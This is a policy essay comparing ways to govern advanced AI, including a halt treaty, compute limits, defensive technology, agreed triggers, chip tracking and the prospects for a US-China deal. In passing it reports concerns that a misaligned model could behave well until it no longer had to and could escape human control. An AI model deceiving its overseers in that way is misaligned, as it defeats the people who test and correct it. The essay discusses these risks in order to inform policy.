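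Scher and colleagues add that people can support a halt without being sure of disaster. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and regulators of nuclear power act on risks hundreds of times less likely. But the benefit of a halt depends on how much of that risk it removes. Suppose a lasting halt would remove all of it, but there is an even chance that the halt would collapse into a new race. The halt would then cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 if the new race were as dangerous as the present one, but would not reduce it at all if the new race were twice as dangerous. Supporters therefore need to show that a halt would last, or at least that its collapse would not lead to a much more dangerous race.

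Even people who accept the danger may want to wait for clearer evidence of it. Halting too early would sacrifice real benefits, and a frightening accident might create the political support that a treaty lacks. MIRI replies that there may be no such warning before a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher add that people interpret the same evidence about AI very differently, so an accident that convinced one government might not convince another. Developers also can't reliably predict, before they train a model, what it will be able to do. If they train a dangerous one, governments have to control how people use AI as well as how they build it.

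The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues freezes training but lets people run existing models. That made sense in August 2025, when they judged that using those models wouldn't do much to bring superintelligence closer. By November 2026, however, METR was attributing most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's own AI. A treaty signed now would probably have to include checks on what people ask their models to do. Scher and colleagues expect such checks to be more invasive and don't know how hard they would be. These developments support their warning about waiting, but also mean that their draft may no longer be enough.

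### A simple limit that goes out of date

A halt also appeals to people who don't trust regulators to decide repeatedly whether a more capable system is safe, as a slowdown would require. A numerical limit leaves less to argue about. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues want a similar cap for AI. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before training it, so they propose limiting computation.

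Like Plan A's ceiling, though, the limit weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. The banned runs are 100 times the size of the largest unmonitored ones, so at that rate better methods would close the gap in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then take a week to train, without being monitored, a model as good as one that had needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began. To keep the gap from closing for 30 years, governments would have to keep training efficiency from improving by more than about 17 per cent a year, compared with about 200 per cent now.

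Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. The technical body could lower the limits in response, but would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

This is why they want to restrict research, which they admit is "normally a bad idea". A halt lasting decades would probably need such restrictions. But a research ban would require much of the judgement that the numerical limit was supposed to avoid. Officials would have to decide whether each new idea "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and a new way to train a medical model might work just as well on a general one.

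The ban might obstruct the research that is supposed to end the halt. If someone invented a training method that made models more honest, the technical body would have to add it to the approved list before anyone could test it in a run above 10²² FLOP. Officials might hesitate to approve the method if it also made models more capable.

American courts could also object. US law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether this is constitutional. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided the question. Inspectors would also struggle to detect a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers. But a ban on publishing and funding such work would probably slow it considerably, since most researchers want a legal job and recognition from their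 colleagues.

### The costs MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt, the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might leak commercial and military secrets. The AI industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

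The draft treaty also gives up some safety by letting countries keep their AI chips, because people get so much use out of existing AI. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them. With the chips still in place, it could move quickly, and the others would depend on good inspections and a willingness to act. The Council could limit annual production of new chips, which would at least keep the overhang smaller than under Plan A.

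If leaders suspected a secret project, they would have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues admit that this could happen and that they can't predict how well their safeguards would prevent it.

### Campaigns for a prohibition

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, begins with national measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those controls from collapsing because of rogue developers or rivalry between states. The 20 years is a target, whereas the length of MIRI's halt depends on conditions. *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes ControlAI's campaign to put the first measures into law, for which the group has drafted bills in Britain and the United States. Countries can pass such laws without waiting for a treaty,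 but MIRI estimates that a law in one country would gain only months.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much shorter text published in October 2025 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has attracted far more support. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people have signed. The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64 per cent in favour and 5 per cent for the status quo.

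The statement doesn't name anyone to decide when scientists agree or how to measure public support. Its prohibition is also much narrower than MIRI's. A signatory could support letting companies train better models for years, as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, while MIRI would ban training runs smaller than some from 2024. Scher and colleagues rightly present the 2026 version of their draft as one way to put the prohibition into practice, but the signatures and the poll don't measure how many people would accept inspectors in data centres and limits on research.

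By September 2026, legislators in both Britain and the United States had proposed bans, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence indefinitely and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. President Trump, speaking at the United Nations the same week, repeated his opposition to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the two sponsors but didn't endorse their ban.

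The bill's wording shows why MIRI prefers to count computation. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The best models of late 2026 arguably do that already. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but a court that read these definitions literally might find that it banned products already on sale.

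## Light rules, defensive technology and agreed triggers

People who think superintelligence is decades away or will never exist expect halts and treaties to do more harm than good. They mostly want governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. People who don't know when superintelligence will arrive have a harder problem, because they need policies that would help if it came in 2029 but do little damage if it didn't.

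### AI as a normal technology

The sceptics' best-developed argument is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

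Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. Even when methods improve suddenly, use can only grow gradually. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it before they gained much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, which used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

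Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will take over, based on the same reasoning. They argue that organisations don't give a system important work until it has done well at less important work. If a robot sent out for paperclips stole them because that was quickest, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a company. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect people to use AI to help detect it.

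They also argue that governments can't compromise between their view and the fear of superintelligence, because some policies that help in one case do harm in the other. Licensing developers and banning the publication of model weights might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, these policies would leave the market to a few companies, and a flaw in one popular model would affect thousands of products. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many people ran Microsoft Windows.

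Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore concentrate on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments would fund research on risks, require companies to report accidents, and help defenders adopt AI. They would also collect better evidence. Researchers know little about how criminals and terrorists use AI, because the main incident database relies on news reports.

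All of this would be useful even if superintelligence were near. But the two also cautiously recommend that governments encourage open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from how they expect. That approach is sensible for most of their programme, but not for open models, because nobody can recall a model once it has been openly released.

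### How the view has held up

In 2025 the essay judged that AI's effect on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but apparently modest. By June 2026, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Two months later Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. Software engineering, at least, has changed much faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest.

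Programming may be unusual, though, since a computer can check the work within seconds. The prediction of slow change looks more plausible for the economy as a whole, and most economists still share it. Even the blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

But an intelligence explosion could happen even if hospitals and law firms adopted AI slowly. It would need only a few AI companies to adopt it quickly, and they are very keen to. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, and that cautious customers and regulators will slow deployment down. When a company uses a new model for its own research, there is no customer or regulator to slow it down. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to this kind of internal use. The sceptics'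 best evidence is therefore Epoch AI's finding that agents working alone did badly at inventing a new training method. Slow adoption in hospitals is much weaker evidence about whether AI research will speed up.

Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their view but haven't abandoned it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they never meant to trivialise the task of adapting to AI, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. They also say they should have made clear that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes. In his slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan concludes that the world has work to do on catastrophic risks but is "on track". Their book is due in 2027.

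Their "normal" future may be stranger than it sounds. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. The 2025 essay relies on people staying in control, but an executive who always takes the AI's advice provides little check on it, even with the authority to refuse.

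### Muddling through

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the British government, objects to grand plans for dealing with powerful AI. The AI Futures Project quotes his criticism of one such plan, Plan A, at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier thinks societies should handle AI as they have handled other technologies, by trial and error, with precautions for a few special risks such as biological weapons. He thinks nobody knows enough to plan the whole transition in advance, and he fears what governments would do with the powers such a plan would give them.

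Krier argues that people learn about AI by building it. If developers had stopped at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, researchers would understand today's models far less well. Outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring of models' reasoning have developed without a treaty. He also doubts that superintelligence has to arrive as a single entity with drives of its own.

Supporters of muddling through often add that markets reward safe products. Mowshowitz lists the belief that the market can handle alignment among the ten most common objections to Plan A. That belief is partly true, because customers don't want an assistant that lies to them or deletes their files, so companies spend money to prevent this.

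Companies have much less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. Suppose a company could earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, five times the gain, so the release would be very bad for the world. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion and its shareholders can expect to profit. Liability law would reduce the problem but couldn't remove it, because a court can't collect more than the company has.

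Trial and error also requires people to notice the errors and survive them. If a misaligned model behaved well until it no longer had to, as Kokotajlo fears, customers would be delighted with it and its maker would profit. He also compares alignment to seat belts and airbags, which cost carmakers money. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he says that alignment may also take extra time, and a company in a race has little to spare.

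The AI Futures Project replies to Krier that Plan A is the best chance to muddle through, because it gives people ten years to experiment, while a race would give them a few months at most. It agrees that stopping at GPT-2 would have been a mistake, which is why Plan A keeps raising capability until about the limit of what people can control. This answers the charge that the plan leaves no room for learning. But one commenter on the reply pointed out that forcing companies to publish their research is a very large change to start with, and that it is fair to object to fixing so much in advance.

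Someone from the AI Futures Project suggested in the same discussion that Krier doesn't really believe in AI far smarter than people, and that most of the disagreement follows from this. Another commenter thought that sceptics often accept the capabilities and doubt only how much they would change the world. The distinction matters for policy because someone who doubts the capabilities can reasonably wait to see whether they appear, while someone who accepts them but expects factories and offices to change slowly still has reason to worry about what happens inside the AI companies in the meantime.

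### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin proposes speeding up the technologies that protect people, an idea he calls defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". *Radical Optionality*, an essay about preparing governments for advanced AI, describes d/acc as a way to avoid a closed, centralised future. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", so supporters favour defences that don't depend on one government or company.

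The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, published a scenario of such a world, with contributions from Buterin. In it, neighbourhoods have their own solar panels and batteries, which earn money by helping to balance the national grid and also provide power when the grid fails. A reader who liked the general approach warned that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' electricity.

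Fist and colleagues, writing for the think tank IFP, recommend d/acc-style defences against the misuse of AI, though they don't use the term. AI could translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of security flaws. Operators of power stations and hospitals could get free computing power and AI tools to find weaknesses before attackers do. To guard against biological attacks, companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their customers and orders, and an $80 million-a-year early-warning system would test wastewater and samples from travellers for new pathogens. Governments would stockpile respirators and test ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air.

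Hackers and pandemics exist with or without superintelligence, so Buterin considers defensive technology worthwhile in either case. It would also make AI progress less disruptive. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and openly available models trail the leading models by around eight months. When a leading company builds a model that can break into computer systems, defenders have about that long to fix the security holes before many others have a similar model.

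Buterin doesn't think defence would be enough if superintelligence came soon. In biology, for example, Fist and colleagues argue that an attacker mainly lacks knowledge, which AI can supply, while a defender needs factories, stockpiles and equipment in buildings. No country can put all of that in place in eight months. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried because they expect whatever stops bioterrorists today to stop those who use AI as well. This is plausible for locks on laboratories and controls on dangerous materials, but less so where the main obstacle has been that few people know how to make a weapon. A misaligned superintelligence could also look for attacks that nobody had prepared for, or might already be running the defences.

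### Triggers agreed in advance

Buterin has therefore also proposed agreeing now on events that would justify a slowdown later. This should appeal to people who disagree about superintelligence. A sceptic who is sure AI will never do the work of a whole research laboratory gives up very little by promising to slow down if it does, and people who expect it to happen soon get a commitment they couldn't get by arguing.

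Fist and colleagues propose a version of this for the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would define the point at which automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If a company passed that point, officials would consider ways to move researchers and computing power from the most dangerous work to safety, defence and wider use of existing AI. CAISI would work out beforehand how to do this without ruining the companies.

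In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht argues that it is too early for specific policies on superintelligence, and that most will be misdirected because nobody yet knows what the technology or the politics will look like. He would prepare governments for the turmoil that human-level AI could cause, including mass job losses and resentment in countries without access to it, so that they can still make good decisions when superintelligence approaches. But he assumes years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and says his argument isn't meant for people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. An agreed trigger would at least give those people something to act on.

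Sceptics of triggers doubt that anybody would honour them. By the time the event happened, the president who had agreed might be out of office, and the company concerned might have a rival a few weeks behind it. Rival governments could also easily disagree about whether the event had happened, since even a company and a well-informed outsider can disagree about the company's own rule. Anthropic says it may soon meet its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, while Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has.

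Some triggers do work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the curbs on trading that followed the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes. American exchanges now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. It helps that everyone can see the index, the exchanges can halt trading themselves, and a short pause does little harm. A trigger for AI would be easier to stick to if an outside body took the measurements and the first consequence were automatic and mild, such as a month of extra testing.

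A trigger that applied to several countries would also need a way to check that each had slowed down. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology to do this. They warn that without better tools, governments might be able to slow the most dangerous research only by stopping frontier development altogether.

### A wishlist for the meantime

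The AI Futures Project has an "incremental AI policy wishlist" of measures governments could take now, without a treaty. Most would have some value even if superintelligence were far away.

| Measure | If superintelligence is near | If it is far off | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budgets, such as 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research | Slows automated AI research | Customers get more AI, but it improves more slowly | Proposal |
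| Chip tracking | Helps governments find chips that a treaty would cover | Makes smuggling harder | In the House defence bill |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can reveal hidden dangers | Employees can report lawbreaking and security flaws | Federal bill introduced in May 2025 |
| Government expertise | Officials are more likely to recognise a crisis | Officials handle cyberattacks and ordinary AI rules better | CAISI exists; IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year |
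| Smaller gap between companies' internal and public models | Outsiders see what is coming | The public gets better models sooner | Proposal |

The compute budget would restrict companies most. If a company now uses 60 per cent of its compute for research, the rule would cut its research compute by two-thirds. If ten times the compute makes research three times as fast, as Kokotajlo has estimated, the company's research would run at about 60 per cent of its former speed. But if its total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, its research compute would return to its old level in under ten months. The rule would therefore delay the company by months unless the government kept lowering the share. Inspectors would also have to tell research from customer service, which is difficult because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of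 tasks, and this looks much like answering customers' requests.

*Is it Actually a Deal?*, which opposes Plan A, supports narrowing the gap between internal and public models because this would help people understand AI and share in its benefits. But a company could comply by releasing its models sooner, which would give defenders less time to prepare.

Some transparency rules are already law. California has passed SB 53, which covers frontier developers, and New York's governor has signed the RAISE Act, a safety and transparency law, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, even for models used only internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it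 can substantially speed up AI research. Such a report would give the government some of the evidence it needs to apply a trigger.

Chip tracking has come closest to becoming federal law. On 8 December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the House had added three chip bills to the annual defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion by smugglers. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on advanced chip sales to China into law, and the Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make the chips.

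One such means is a "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres away. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

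Pings might not become compulsory, though. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) reads the version that a House committee approved in March as letting the Commerce Department choose another method, such as "periodic" inspections. A smuggler who knew when the inspectors were coming could put the chips back for the day. That version also gave the department up to a year after the law passed to require any security mechanism. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so on his timeline that year could take up about half of the time left.

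## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Congress can require companies to track chips or report incidents without China's agreement, but a verified slowdown needs Beijing's consent, and in practice so does a halt. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls a joint regulatory regime the "linchpin" of Plan A. Mowshowitz's list of objections to the plan starts with the claims that America would never do it and that China would never do it. He takes the symmetry among the plan's critics as a sign in the plan's favor. But either objection, if correct, would be enough to prevent a deal.

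### The range of possible deals

Two governments can agree only on terms that both prefer to no deal. Negotiation theorists call the set of such terms the bargaining range. Its width depends on what each government expects to happen without a deal, and on how much each minds the other doing well.

Suppose a deal would fix each country's share of the world's most advanced AI. Without a deal, both governments expect the United States to end up with 70 per cent and China with 30 if catastrophe is avoided, but they see a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A deal would halve that chance. For Washington, having no deal is worth 60 per cent of 70, or 42. A deal gives it an 80 per cent chance of getting its agreed share, so it will accept anything above 52.5 per cent, since 80 per cent of 52.5 is also 42. By the same reasoning, Beijing needs at least 22.5 per cent,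 so both would accept a deal that gives the United States between 52.5 and 77.5 per cent.

The range narrows if each government also wants to do better than the other. The table represents this by subtracting a fraction of the rival's share from a government's own.

| What the governments want and expect | Lowest US share Washington accepts | Highest US share Beijing accepts | Width of the range |
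|---|---|---|---|
| Each cares only about its own share | 52.5% | 77.5% | 25 points |
| Each subtracts a quarter of its rival's share | 57.5% | 72.5% | 15 points |
| Each subtracts two-thirds of its rival's share | 62.5% | 67.5% | 5 points |
| Each cares only about the gap | 65% | 65% | None |
| Own share only, but China expects to get 50% without a deal | 52.5% | 62.5% | 10 points |
| Own share only, but each expects to get 70% without a deal | 52.5% | 47.5% | No deal possible |

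The range comes entirely from the deal's reduction of the danger. If both governments put the risk at 60 per cent without a deal and still at 20 per cent with one, the range in the top row would double. Governments that cared only about their position relative to each other would be no closer to a deal, because mutual ruin would leave neither ahead.

### Would China want one?

The AI Futures Project expects fear of losing to make China willing to negotiate. In its scenario, the United States has a significant lead in AI by 2029, and an advantage in compute that will extend it. The project argues that the more powerful AI gets, "the scarier it will be to fall behind". Misaligned AI would also endanger both countries.

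*Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders will see their position this way. The United States is ahead in AI models, space launches and airliners, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, humanoid robots and a growing number of other fields. The paper also questions whether the American lead in AI will last, whether a lead of some months would bring dominance, and whether Beijing would notice the danger even if it were real. To agree, a rising and confident China would have to decide within a few years that only one of the most invasive deals in history could save it.

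One of the scenario's authors conceded that this would weaken the case for expecting China to want a deal, but argued that it would give Washington more reason to want one, since the country falling behind usually wants a deal. That argument holds if the two governments agree about who is falling behind. If each expects to win, as in the last row of the table, they may have nothing to offer each other, even though a deal would make both safer.

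The terms that would attract Beijing might also put off Washington. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. American politicians would object to those concessions. If the deal instead protected a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better monitoring can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but it can't make the terms attractive to either government.

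Friedman also objects to the AI Futures Project's expectation that the Communist Party will change its mind once the stakes become obvious. Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to better AI from an international consortium that exposes secret research, limits the armed forces and reduces the Party's power. They regard technological self-reliance as essential to the regime's survival.

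This is a good reason to doubt that China will simply come to agree. It doesn't rule out a deal, because the two governments want different things, which normally makes a trade possible. When American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The talks achieved little. The obvious bargain would be "chips for safety", in which Washington relaxes its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. But chips also give the United States its lead, so this trade faces the problem Friedman describes.

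A deal that suits both sides when they sign it may later stop suiting one of them. Suppose they agree on a 70 per cent American share, and after five years of shared research both think that an open race would end evenly. The range of American shares acceptable to both would then run from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent, so Beijing would want new terms. This is a particular risk for Plan A because it deliberately helps China catch up.

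Friedman thinks each government would also need some of the other's strengths. Washington would have to direct private companies and move their data centres faster than courts, Congress and state governments usually allow. Beijing would have to open military-linked sites to auditors and accept outside limits on the Party's discretion. He would start with much smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, notices of large projects and access to declared civilian data centres, in exchange for concessions that either side could withdraw.

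### What nuclear agreements show

People on both sides of this debate appeal to the history of nuclear weapons, which offers examples of long agreements and short ones.

| Agreement | How long it lasted | How inspectors checked it | Who gave something up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation treaty | In force since 1970 | International inspections, mostly in countries without the bomb | Mainly countries that had no bomb |
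| START I | 1994 to 2009 | Satellites, data exchanges and visits to bases | Washington and Moscow, about equally |
| New START | 2011 to 2026, though Russia suspended it in 2023 | The same, with up to 18 visits a year to each side | Washington and Moscow, equally |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 until the US withdrawal in 2018 | Close monitoring of Iran's nuclear sites | Iran, in return for relief from sanctions |

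In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo describes the non-proliferation treaty as a case of the leading power restraining itself to get a deal. It is a weak precedent, because although the United States promised to pursue disarmament and not to help others get the bomb, it kept its arsenal, as did the Soviet Union. That may be part of why the treaty has lasted so long, since the strongest countries had good reason to preserve it. An equivalent treaty for AI would let the two leading countries continue development and stop everyone else. Inspectors under the non-proliferation treaty also missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, which was discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

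START is closer to what Plan A needs. Two hostile governments cut their most important weapons and let each other's officers count them. START I alone lasted 15 years, longer than the slowdown in *AI 2040*. But the two arsenals were already about equal, so neither country had to give up a lead or accept second place. Small violations also mattered less. A few dozen hidden warheads wouldn't have won a war against a country with more than a thousand, while a hidden AI project might win if it reached automated research first. Warheads also changed slowly, so negotiators could set a limit and leave it for a decade, whereas a limit on AI training would need revising every year or two.

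The last years of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, are more encouraging than they look. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, yet when Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, it said it would stay within the limits. Both countries could still watch each other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites would be less useful for checking an AI agreement, because they can find a data centre but can't show what the chips inside are doing.

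The Iran deal failed for a different reason, which was that a new president, Donald Trump, thought its terms were bad. Good verification couldn't change that, and he pulled out even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main commitments. Barack Obama had made the deal without the Senate's approval, which made it easier to abandon. A formal treaty with China would need 67 votes in the Senate, and even ratification might not stop a later president from withdrawing, since Trump also took the United States out of a ratified treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Washington seemed to think it had little to lose by leaving the Iran deal, whereas a president who left Plan A would stand to lose the country's new data centres if China carried out its threat.

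### What the two governments said in 2026

Washington and Beijing agreed on one narrow point in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping promised to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* calls the statement terse but striking.

In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI in general, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, although the announcement from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, *China, U.S.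 agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

The day after the visit, Trump ruled out anything more. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, and said that the country was leading China "by a lot". He also rejected the kind of openness that Plan A calls for, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

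By November the administration sounded slightly more open. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), though he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at the summit there, but the next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent gave the only specific example, saying that the two leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

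Chinese officials have talked about the danger more readily, although not consistently. In September, Beijing dismissed American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering". In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Yet a news report from the same week, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), describes Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the risks American researchers had warned about. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

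Three days before that meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. China's AI companies don't seem to be planning to slow down either. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

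The essay is evidence that belief in a shared danger has reached people close to power in Beijing, and that belief widens the range of deals both countries would accept. But a country that is behind gives up very little by praising safety, and it may benefit if the leader slows down as a result. An offer to let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be much better evidence.

The US midterm elections in November affected the prospects for domestic AI law more than those for a treaty. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. They can then hold hearings and pass AI bills, but Trump can veto the bills, and he will conduct relations with China until January 2029. A Congress concerned about AI won't necessarily be friendlier to Beijing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists shifting politics in Washington, new US curbs on AI chips and an unfinished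 tariff deal among the things that could strain the improved relations between the two countries.

### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that, because an agreement looks so hard to reach, he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Negotiators could then point to a working system with known costs instead of an untested design.

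The risk to the United States would depend on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. Suppose American companies start eight months ahead and new rules halve their pace. If Chinese companies also slowed by half, the lead would stay the same. If they slowed by a quarter, they would gain three months a year and catch up in 32 months. If they didn't slow at all, they would catch up in 16 months. The last few months of the lead would probably take longest to close, because a company that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. Washington would therefore have some time to see whether China responded, and could loosen the rules if it didn't.

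Some parts of Plan A suit this approach better than others. Limiting the compute companies use for research would slow Americans down without giving China anything directly. Compulsory publication of research would give Beijing the algorithms, which Friedman considers one of the deal's main attractions for China, and Washington would get nothing in return. So it makes sense to begin with the compute limits and save publication for the negotiations.

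Countries have sometimes persuaded a rival to give up weapons by doing so first. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. The approach failed badly with biological weapons. Richard Nixon gave them up in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union joined a treaty that banned them but had no inspectors. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An American law on AI research could begin an exchange like the one in 1991, but Washington would still need a way to see inside Chinese data centres before it relied on China's commitments.

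## Who gains power and who is watched under each path

An inspection system that lets the US government inspect Chinese data centres, and the Chinese government inspect American ones, could also show each government what its own citizens do with AI. Some people therefore oppose a verified slowdown because they fear concentrated power, while others support it out of the same fear. Séb Krier, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks reactions to such proposals depend mostly on whether people worry about AI systems taking over, companies taking over, or governments abusing their power.

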